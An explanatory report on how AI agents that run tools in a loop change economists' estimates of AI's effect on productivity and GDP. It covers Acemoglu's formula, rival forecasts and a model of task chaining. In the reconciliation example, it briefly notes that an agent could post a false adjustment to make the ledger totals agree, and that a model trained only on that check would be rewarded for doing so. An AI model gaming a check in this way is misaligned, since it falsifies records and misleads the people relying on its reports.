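# AI agents and economic growth: how systems that carry out tasks change the estimates

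## What is an AI agent, and what does it do that earlier models did not?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps. It chooses an action, uses software to carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next action. Most of the agents that companies now sell run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered one request at a time, and the user decided what to do with the answer. In 2023 and 2024, when economists made the first careful estimates of AI's effect on growth, they had chatbots of this kind, called assistants, in mind.

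The distinction between assistants and agents matters to economists because an office task seldom consists of a single question. Someone has to find the documents, move figures from one system to another, notice discrepancies, and check the result. An assistant can help with any one of these steps while a person carries the work from one to the next, which an agent can partly do itself.

### The loop

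A language model on its own can only write text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how software turns that text into action. Along with the user's request, the model receives a list of tools, such as searching the web, running code, changing a file or querying a database, with a description of each. When a tool would help, the model writes a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the details, such as a search for every invoice from one supplier in March. The program around the model, which holds the passwords and connections, executes the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then continues writing.

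An agent repeats this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the cycle as planning, acting and observing, and call the surrounding program the harness. A run goes like this:

1. A person states a goal.
2. The model, working from the goal and the record so far, writes either a tool call or a final answer.
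3. If it wrote a tool call, the harness executes it, or first asks a person to approve it.
4. The harness adds the result to the record, error messages included.
5. The cycle returns to step 2 until the model writes a final answer, the harness reaches a preset limit, or a person steps in.

The loop adds something that a longer answer would not because the result in step 4 comes from outside the model. An agent that runs a sum as code has the right figure in its record, whereas a chatbot that gets the sum wrong carries on from the wrong figure. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company published in December 2024, stresses the importance of this "ground truth" at every step. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, though developers commonly set a maximum. Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that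 an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### One task, done two ways

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler has to reconcile a supplier's March statement with the firm's own ledger. The supplier lists 42 invoices worth £61,480, but the ledger shows that the firm owes £63,020. The clerk must explain the £1,540 difference before the firm pays.

In 2023 the clerk could paste both lists into a chatbot and ask what did not match. If the chatbot answered correctly, it would report that invoice 2207, for £1,900, appears in the ledger twice and that invoice 2219, for £360, does not appear there. The clerk would still have to find the missing invoice, make sure the goods arrived and correct the books. An agent with access to the mailbox, the ledger and the warehouse records starts from a single instruction to reconcile the March statement and ask before changing anything.

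| Step | With a 2023 chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the statement and ledger entries | The clerk exports both and pastes them in | The agent opens the statement and queries the ledger. The first query fails on a wrong column name; the agent reads the error and rewrites it |
| Compare the lists | The chatbot proposes two mismatches; the clerk checks them | The agent writes a short comparison script and runs it |
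| Find invoice 2219 | The clerk searches the mailbox | The agent searches the mailbox and finds the invoice in a message to a colleague on leave |
| Check that the goods arrived | The clerk looks in the warehouse records | The agent queries the warehouse records |
| Correct the ledger | The clerk makes both entries | The agent drafts both entries, the clerk approves them, and the harness posts them |
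| Confirm the balance | The clerk adds up again | The agent reruns its script and gets a difference of zero |
| Tell the supplier | The chatbot drafts an email; the clerk copies it out and sends it | The agent drafts the email; the clerk approves it |

The clerk acts in every row of the middle column, but in the right-hand column the clerk only gives an instruction and approves two things. The chatbot helped with the comparison, arguably the part that takes the most thought, and with some of the wording, but it could not do the fetching and copying that make up the rest of the job.

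An agent can also do damage that a chatbot cannot. If the agent had posted a single "adjustment" of £1,540, the totals would have agreed, but the ledger would have contained a false entry.

### What had to improve

Some programmers wrote the loop in 2023, but it worked badly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

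Some of the improvement came from better tool use. Early models tended to garble the format of a tool call or name a tool that did not exist, so developers trained later models on the format. They also made the tools harder to misuse. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent kept getting file locations wrong after it moved to another folder, and the mistakes stopped when they changed the tool to require a file's full path. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gave software services a common way to describe their functions to a model, so developers did not have to build every connection from scratch.

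Earlier models also had limited memory. As Willison notes, the record of earlier steps is the agent's short-term memory, and every query, error message and document makes it longer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could take in roughly 3,000 words at once. That was enough for the wholesaler's March statement but not for a year's ledger. By 2025 several commercial models accepted hundreds of thousands of words. Agents can also use a tool to save notes to a file and read them back later, which gives them a longer memory.

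Reid and colleagues stress the change in training. Language models first learn by predicting text, which teaches them what a written reconciliation looks like but gives them little practice in carrying one out. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides that practice. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes successful sequences of actions more likely. This can reinforce habits such as reading an error message and trying another query.

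The method depends on how well the result can be checked. Programming suits it very well because a test suite quickly shows whether code works. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the result. Reconciliation falls between the two. A program can test whether the difference is zero, but a model trained on that test alone would receive full reward for the bogus adjustment.

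### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. In March 2023, a free program named Auto-GPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a loop and drew wide attention, although it often repeated steps without making progress. That June, OpenAI added function calling, a fixed format for tool requests, to its models. Weber finds ReAct's loop of reasoning and acting in the coding agents of four major providers today.

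Progress on agents sped up in late 2024. OpenAI's o1, released in September, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In October Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Agent products followed in 2025: OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, in January; Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February; and ChatGPT agent in July. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) use the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 as the dividing line for their study of hiring, because they judge that it greatly extended what agents could do. Of the 30 leading agents catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 were released or gained major new agent features during 2024 and 2025.

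In 2026 agents began to keep running between requests. OpenAI announced its "dots" on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot has a browser on a separate cloud machine and can reach over 4,000 apps through plugins. A dot keeps working after the user closes the chat. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A person still sets the agent's general responsibility, but the agent now finds some tasks that the person never asked for.

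### Steps, autonomy, tools and teams

Sellers use "agentic" to describe systems that take many steps, systems that work unsupervised, systems with access to a lot of software, and groups of agents that work together. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, even though it can do very little. Another agent may have a browser, a code editor and a file system but little autonomy, because it consults its user before each step. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. They argue that a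 developer can choose any of these levels for the same model with the same tools.

At the wholesaler, such choices decide how much of the clerk's time the agent frees. If reconciling one statement takes 25 tool calls and the clerk has to approve each one, the agent saves hardly any time. If the agent may read the ledger but not write to it, it can explain the £1,540 and leave the correction to the clerk. In a team of agents, a coordinating agent could assign each of 300 suppliers to a separate agent. All 300 statements might be ready within the hour, but the clerk would then have 300 sets of entries to approve.

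The term "agentic AI" has no settled meaning. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD summary, uses it only for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods, and calls a single system an "AI agent". Weber notes that other authors count single agents as agentic AI too.

### Where definitions disagree

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition describes what an agent accomplishes and Anthropic's describes how it works, and many products satisfy only one of them.

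Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether a chatbot that can search the web counts as one. Staufer and colleagues exclude it from their index, which covers only systems that can make at least three tool calls on their own and can change something on a computer as well as read from it. Willison's definition includes it if the model uses the results of one search to choose the next. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, so the chatbot would qualify even without search. Borri and colleagues need something they can count in usage records, so they classify any model response that ends in a tool call as agentic, which can include a single web search.

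A fixed script that calls a model might run every night, have the model extract the number and amount from each new invoice, compare them with the ledger and email the clerk a list of mismatches. It fits OpenAI's wording well enough, because it finishes its work on the firm's behalf with nobody present. Anthropic classes it as a workflow, because a programmer set its steps in advance, and Reid and colleagues would exclude it because it has no loop. Yet 13 of the 30 entries in the index are business platforms that typically embed agent actions in workflows of this general kind.

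For productivity, it is more useful to ask whether a person has to carry the work from one step to the next than whether a system is called an agent. Scripts have removed that need in predictable cases for decades. The nightly script would have flagged invoice 2219 as missing and stopped there, because nobody had written a rule for checking the mailbox of a colleague on leave. An agent can take on some of those exceptions.

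### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a year or a quarter. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting, so a baker's flour counts once, within the price of the bread. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because total factor productivity (TFP) rises, meaning that the same people produce more with the same equipment.

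Economists separate the two with growth accounting, a method that goes back to Robert Solow's work in 1957. In its simplest form:

growth in output = α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in hours + growth in TFP

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in many textbook examples. Subtracting growth in hours from both sides gives labour productivity:

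growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + α × (growth in capital − growth in hours)

The last term is capital deepening. If hours stay flat, capital grows by 3 per cent and output grows by 2 per cent, capital deepening accounts for one percentage point and TFP for the other. Nobody observes TFP directly; it is the output growth that measured inputs don't account for. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) object in *The Agentic Economy* that this combines models, computing power and much else in one technology term. They also concede that no worldwide data yet exist on the tasks firms delegate to AI, so the older accounts are still the ones statisticians can fill in.

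Under these definitions, if the agent saves the wholesaler's clerk two hours but the firm pays for the same hours and sells no more than before, measured labour productivity does not change. It rises when the freed time goes into something customers will pay for, or when the firm pays for fewer hours.

To model a whole economy, economists treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which people, machines or both can perform. Borri and colleagues trace this approach to two papers. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane showed that computers replace workers in some activities and make them more useful in others. In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo showed how automation moves tasks from labour to capital, while new tasks for people can offset the loss. This approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks, so a technology can take over one task without eliminating the job.

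Automation means that AI does a task itself, and augmentation means that a person does it with AI's help. The same work can count as either, depending on how finely we divide it. The wholesaler's agent automates two steps, searching for invoice 2219 and comparing the lists. But it augments the whole task, the reconciliation, as long as the clerk has to approve the entries and take responsibility for them.

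## How were AI's growth effects estimated before agents?

By the end of 2023 economists had a few good experiments in which people used a chatbot to write, program or answer customers faster. To estimate the effect on GDP, they still had to work out how much of the economy consists of tasks like these, how many of them firms would find worth doing with AI, and how the savings add up. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu did this by multiplying four numbers. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, far less than banks and consultancies were forecasting at the time. The paper circulated from April 2024 and was published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, and several later estimates reuse its method with other numbers.

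### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu starts from the task-based approach and names four ways in which AI could raise productivity. It can automate tasks, augment people's work on them, improve the machines that already do a task, or make new tasks possible. He counted only automation and augmentation. To add up their effects he used a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement, it gives:

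growth in TFP = the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving in that task)

Suppose a country has a GDP of £1,000 and spends £20 of it on bookkeeping, and a new tool makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper. The same books now cost £18, which leaves £2 for other things, so TFP rises by 0.2%. This is bookkeeping's 2% share of GDP multiplied by the 10% saving.

The sum leaves out some smaller effects. Firms will buy more bookkeeping now that it costs less, some bookkeepers will change jobs, and other prices will move. These changes add little in a competitive economy, because the last pound people spend on bookkeeping is worth about as much to them as the last pound they spend on anything else. If firms respond to the lower price by buying 5% more bookkeeping, the additional benefit is about 5p, compared with the £2 of direct savings.

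The theorem requires competitive markets and small changes. If bookkeeping became almost free, its share of spending would shift as its price fell, so the starting share of 2% would no longer give the right estimate. Hulten's own version weights each industry's productivity gain by that industry's gross output relative to the size of the whole economy, as the economics blog haskelecon (2025) explains. Those weights add up to more than one because industries sell to each other, so cheaper steel also means cheaper cars. The task shares of GDP that Acemoglu used add up to one.

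Even an enormous gain in a small part of the economy therefore adds little overall. Anyone who accepts the theorem and still expects AI to have a large effect has to show that it will cut costs deeply, cut them across a large share of all work, or both.

### Which tasks AI could speed up

Acemoglu took his first number from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's description of 1,016 occupations, which breaks them down into 19,265 tasks such as cashing cheques or monitoring a computer system. For each task, human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time that a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. They chose between these labels:

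- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time. Repairing a faulty machine is an example, because most of the work needs hands.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model can halve the time through a chat window alone, as with translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chat window is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built around the model that would halve the time. Such software might search a company's own documents, fetch current facts from the internet or handle longer texts.

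The label E3 covered tasks that need image capabilities, and the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis. They told the annotators to imagine a model that could take in 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year. Their examples of E2 include booking a restaurant table and negotiating a contract. Prescribing an antihistamine is also E2, since a doctor still has to make the final decision.

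The human annotators put 15% of tasks in E1, and GPT-4 put 14% there. Adding E2 raised the totals to 47% and 56%, so more than two-thirds of the potential they found depended on software that mostly did not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues called the share in E1 alone α and the share in E1 or E2 ζ. Their preferred measure, β, counts each E2 task as half, because building the software takes further investment. β is 31% using the human ratings and 35% using GPT-4's.

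Reconciling the wholesaler's March statement would probably count as E2, because a chat window alone cannot fetch the records. In 2023 a firm would have had to commission software to fetch them.

These labels measure theoretical exposure, meaning what AI could speed up, regardless of when or whether anyone uses it. They also depend on judgement. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but did not work in most of the occupations they rated, and that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary. On the β measure, GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed about two-thirds of the time.

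Changing the model that rates the tasks mattered even more. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the same tasks and rubric and found that the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the three researchers, reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 scores are still the standard input for policy work, even though they reflect one early model and American job descriptions.

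To get from these data to a share of GDP, Acemoglu used a finer version in which GPT-4 had estimated how much of each task AI could automate, in steps of 25%. He counted a task as exposed only if the figure was above 50%, which left 4,089 tasks. He grouped these into occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of total US pay. The result was 20%, which he took to be the share of GDP as well.

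### The other three numbers

AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the worker. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. As reported in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, were also cost-effective. Much of the cost came from adapting a system to each workplace. Acemoglu applied the 23% to all tasks exposed to AI, although most of them involve language. He called this "not an innocuous step" and said he had no other source.

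Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task from two 2023 experiments. Noy and Zhang recruited professionals online and gave them writing jobs of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and their work scored 18% higher for quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer service company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies to staff. Staff with the tool resolved requests about 14% faster on average, but the best fifth did not improve. Acemoglu averaged the two speed gains to get 27%, which he treated as a saving in labour cost, and ignored quality.

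Acemoglu left the largest available result out of his estimate. Peng and colleagues had asked freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, and those using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. Acemoglu considered the task too well defined, and too close to the tool's training material, to represent office work in general.

The fourth number is needed because the experiments measured working time, while the cost of a task also includes equipment and other capital. Acemoglu calculated from US national accounts that labour receives 53.5% of value added in the industries where exposed tasks are found, compared with 57.6% in the economy as a whole. A 27% saving in labour costs therefore reduces the total cost of a task by 14.4%.

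The calculation then runs:

- share of GDP affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- overall cost saving on affected tasks: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output from the same workers and equipment, by 0.66% over ten years. This adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would also invest. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income, which Acemoglu put at 0.43. This gives 1.16%. With a stronger response from investment, he got 1.56%.

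Moderate changes to the inputs do not change Acemoglu's estimate much. When he added the programming experiment to the average, the TFP gain rose from 0.66% to 0.89%. When he assumed that the cost of AI would fall by 10% a year, the share of tasks worth automating rose from 23% to 30% and the gain was again about 0.9%. He still regarded 0.66% as an upper bound, because fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and firms usually need years to reorganise around a new technology. The investment figure is weak evidence about later adoption, since it predates ChatGPT, which anyone with a browser could use. The cost of reorganisation is a stronger reason to expect a smaller gain, and his formula has no term for it.

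### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu gave a second, lower estimate because he thought the experiments had covered the kind of work that suits AI best. He calls a task easy to learn if there is a reliable measure of success and a simple link between what someone does and whether it succeeds. Boiling an egg and writing a common piece of code both meet these conditions. Finding the cause of a persistent cough meets neither, because the right treatment depends on the patient's history and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. Here a model mostly learns from what doctors usually do, so it will tend towards the average doctor's performance. Agent training runs into much the same limit in fields such as law.

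To sort the exposed tasks, his research assistant classified 500 of them by hand as easy or hard and also labelled the verbs and work activities that occur in the descriptions. "Compute", "draft" and "record" went on the easy list, for example, and "diagnose", "advise" and "care" on the hard one. A statistical model trained on these labels then classified the rest. By pay, 72.6% of exposed work came out as easy. For easy tasks Acemoglu kept the labour saving of 27%. For hard tasks nobody had any evidence, and he assumed 7%, half the gain in the customer service study. After adjusting for labour's share, these become 14.4% and 3.7%:

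0.046 × (0.726 × 0.144 + 0.274 × 0.037) = 0.0053, or 0.53%

The 7% is a guess, and he presents it as one, but it has little effect on the result. The formula would give 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and the earlier 0.66% if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. The 20% and the 23% matter far more.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Two months after Acemoglu's paper first circulated, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into his formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and arrived at 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and with those that Korinek and colleagues chose in 2026 for a similar formula. The last column below shows the result of replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, from the top down.

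| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 0.66% → 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The 57% hardly matters. Aghion and Bunel credit it to Acemoglu, whose published paper has 53.5%. The other three replacements reflect real disagreements.

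The 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who matched AI's capabilities with the abilities that occupations require instead of rating individual tasks. Two task-based studies had given figures below 20%. Aghion and Bunel multiplied the 60% by savings that researchers had measured on tasks AI was known to be good at. Their result is probably too high, because someone whose job draws on abilities that AI has may still save much less than 40% of their time. Acemoglu's cut-off has the opposite effect, because it excludes a task if AI could do only half of it.

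On the second input, Aghion and Bunel have the better argument. The 23% is the share that was worth automating at the prices of the time, and using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated that if computing costs kept falling by about 22% a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu had already argued that computing is only part of the cost, and that programming and data will not get cheaper at the same pace.

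To estimate the saving per task, Aghion and Bunel included the programming experiment. From the customer service study, they used the productivity gain of about 25% after three months, when staff had learnt to use the tool, rather than the 14% gain in the first month. Averaging 55.8%, 40% and 25% gave them a saving of 40%.

They also reported that the formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest published value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest.

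Aghion and Bunel's other method compares AI with earlier technologies instead of analysing tasks. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread through factories in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom from 1996 to 2007. If AI matched one of these episodes, it would raise annual productivity growth by the same amount over the next decade. The comparison cannot show that AI will have as large an effect. They also expected the effect to end once the whole economy had adopted AI.

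### The other forecasts of the time

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey had published much larger estimates in 2023, which Acemoglu cites as the claims he set out to test. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. McKinsey forecast 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of additional annual GDP growth in advanced economies, but its forecast included other automation technologies.

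Three economists at the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, built on Acemoglu's method. In a later version of their work, they estimated that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to the abstract quoted in himaginary's Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed gradual adoption and estimated a total gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026).

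These numbers are not directly comparable because some measure TFP and others measure labour productivity or GDP. In the last column of the table, annual figures are multiplied by ten without compounding. TFP figures are also divided by 0.57, following Acemoglu's rule for when capital grows in step with output.

| Estimate | Published | Quantity | Horizon | Points a year | Ten-year gain in output |
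|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | US labour productivity | 10 years | 1.5 | 15% |
| McKinsey, with other automation | 2023 | GDP, advanced economies | 10 years | 1.5–3.4 | 15–34% |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | TFP | 10 years | 0.07 | 1.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 2024 | TFP | 10 years | 0.68 | 12% |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | 2024 | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.8–1.3 | 8–13% |
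| OECD economists | 2024, revised 2025 | TFP | 10 years | 0.3–0.9 | 5–16% |
| Penn Wharton | 2024–25 | Productivity level | to 2035 | 0.1–0.2 at peak | 1.5% |

On this basis, Goldman Sachs is less of an outlier than it first appears, since its 15% is within the OECD economists' range and not far above Aghion and Bunel's 12%. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton are much lower, at between 1% and 2%. tecunningham (2025), who collected growth forecasts with their dates and assumptions, also includes a May 2024 paper from the Bank for International Settlements with a gain of 2.5%, compared with 0.07% for Acemoglu the month before.

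### What these estimates held fixed

All the task-based estimates were based on AI roughly as it was in 2023 and projected how far its use would spread. The annotators who labelled the tasks had to picture a model that could read up to 2,000 words, a small fraction of what commercial models accepted by 2025. Eloundou and colleagues allowed for better software through their E2 category, but they wrote that their measurements would "necessarily" miss how the models' potential developed. Aghion and Bunel allowed for AI getting cheaper, but not for it doing more kinds of work.

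The evidence on savings came from short tasks on which a person worked with an AI assistant. Noy and Zhang's participants wrote short documents, Peng's programmers built one small server, and the customer service staff resolved individual customers' requests. In each case a person decided what to do with the AI's text or code and then took the next step, so these studies could not show what happens when AI carries work from one step to the next. The formula also leaves this out, because it adds up the savings on each task separately. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks depend on the completion of others, and that their results would be largely invalid if a list of tasks described a job poorly.

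Acemoglu's estimate also excludes new products and tasks, because they are hard to measure and because he thought the industry was concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. He agreed that new tasks could raise productivity by more than savings on existing ones, as they had with electricity and the internet. Some new products might also do harm. In a deliberately rough calculation based on a study of social media, he showed how manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to GDP while leaving people 0.72% worse off.

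The estimates also left out faster research. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years. Aghion and Bunel thought AI would help researchers, but they could not put a number on it and called their estimate a lower bound in that respect. This omission affects the growth rate as well as the level of output. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised output per hour once, as people adopted it, and then stopped adding to growth. A technology that speeds up invention, as the microscope did, can keep adding to growth for much longer. The four-number formula can only describe one-time gains like those from the light bulb.

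## Why could doing many steps in a row raise productivity more than help with single steps?

Handing a step to an AI takes time because a person has to describe what they want, supply facts that the AI cannot see, and check the result. The wholesaler's clerk spent several minutes doing this for a comparison that the chatbot produced in seconds. If a step takes ten minutes by hand and five minutes to hand over and check, AI can save at most half the time, however good the model becomes.

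An agent that carries out six steps in a row needs one set of instructions and one check, while an assistant that helps with one step at a time needs six of each. The early estimates left out this saving.

### A ten-step job

Suppose the clerk also writes a monthly report on customers who pay late. By hand, the report takes 100 minutes, in ten steps of ten minutes each. With an assistant, the clerk spends two minutes explaining each step and three minutes checking it. The assistant gets a step right 95% of the time, and after a failure the clerk explains and checks again. Each step then takes 5 ÷ 0.95 = 5.3 minutes on average, and the report takes 53 minutes.

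Now the clerk gives steps 3 to 8 to an agent as one job. The agent pulls the open invoices, matches them with payments, sets aside disputed ones, counts the days overdue, ranks the customers and drafts a summary. The clerk explains the job once and checks the result once, which takes 12 minutes because there is more to check. All six steps go right in 0.95⁶ = 74% of attempts, so this part takes about 16 minutes on average, counting repeated attempts. The other four steps still take 21 minutes, so the whole report takes 37.

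These figures are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on how reliable the AI is and how long the single check takes. The table gives the clerk's time in minutes for the whole report.

| Arrangement | 99% success per step | 95% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI with a check after every step | 51 | 53 | 59 |
| Six-step chain, 5 minutes to explain and check | 26 | 28 | 37 |
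| Six-step chain, 12 minutes | 33 | 37 | 55 |
| Six-step chain, 25 minutes | 47 | 55 | 90 |

If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chain is worth using as long as explaining and checking it takes less than 23 minutes. At 85%, the limit falls to 13 minutes, because the agent gets all six steps right in only 38% of attempts. If the check takes 25 minutes at 85%, the clerk would do almost as well without any AI.

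### How a firm chooses

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into an economic model. A firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce anything. A worker can do a step by hand, or the step can be augmented, meaning that AI does it while the worker gives the instructions and checks the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in one run, called a chain, and the worker checks only the last one. The earlier steps are automated, since nobody checks them. Outside a chain, the worker always checks AI's work.

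The costs, in the worker's time, are:

cost of an augmented step = time to instruct and check one attempt ÷ AI's chance of success

cost of a chain = time to instruct and check its last step ÷ the chance that every step succeeds

Dividing by the chance of success accounts for retries, since an AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The firm picks the arrangement with the lowest total cost. It cannot decide each step separately, because the cost of giving a step to AI depends on whether a person or AI does the steps next to it.

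Standard task models in economics assign each task to whoever has the comparative advantage in it, which here means whoever costs less. Demirer and colleagues use a three-step example to show that this can be the wrong choice. The times below are in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Instruct and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | AI alone, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
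| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the worker should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, they take 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore does better by giving AI the middle step too, even though the worker is almost twice as fast as AI at that step.

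The gain comes from the first step. AI does it reliably, but when the step is done separately, instructing and checking the AI takes as long as doing the work. In the chain, nobody has to check that step. The middle step is included because it lies between the other two. If the firm chained only the middle and last steps, they would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if the worker did the middle step and AI did the last.

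The example makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the worker notices every failure and tries again, even though the chain fails about three times out of four. Demirer and colleagues also assume that a long chain takes no longer to check than its last step alone, as in the 5-minute row of the clerk's table. They point out that the argument still holds if each added step lengthens the check, as long as the extra checking takes less time than the step would have taken otherwise. Finally, they treat running the AI as free, as it is under a flat subscription, but failed attempts would cost money if the agent were billed by use.

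### Why the order of the steps matters

A job might have two steps that suit AI fairly well (8 minutes by hand, 6 to instruct and check, 70% success) and two that suit it badly (6 minutes by hand, 3.5 to instruct and check, 30% success). If they alternate, no chain is worth forming, and the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps come one after the other, having AI do both in a chain takes the worker 12.2 minutes on average, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes, even though the share of steps that suit AI is still one half.

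An exposure score would therefore rate the two arrangements the same. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Burnham gives teaching as a real example. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI can take over several preparation steps in a row. A tutor needs the student's answer before nearly every step. The two jobs contain similar tasks, but an agent can take over much less of the tutor's work.

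### Why better AI can bring little and then a jump

Demirer and colleagues also worked out what happens to a two-step job as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. On the easy step, AI's chance of success equals its quality, and on the hard step it equals that quality raised to the eleventh power. AI of quality 0.9 therefore succeeds 90% of the time on the easy step and 31% on the hard one.

Until AI quality reaches 0.5, the worker does both steps by hand in 14 minutes, and better AI doesn't shorten the job. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the firm uses AI for the easy step only. Raising quality from 0.7 to 0.9 shortens the job by 1.3 minutes, from 11.7 to 10.4. Above 0.92, the firm chains the two steps. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 saves 3 minutes, although the improvement in quality is a quarter as large. At 0.99, the job takes 4.5 minutes.

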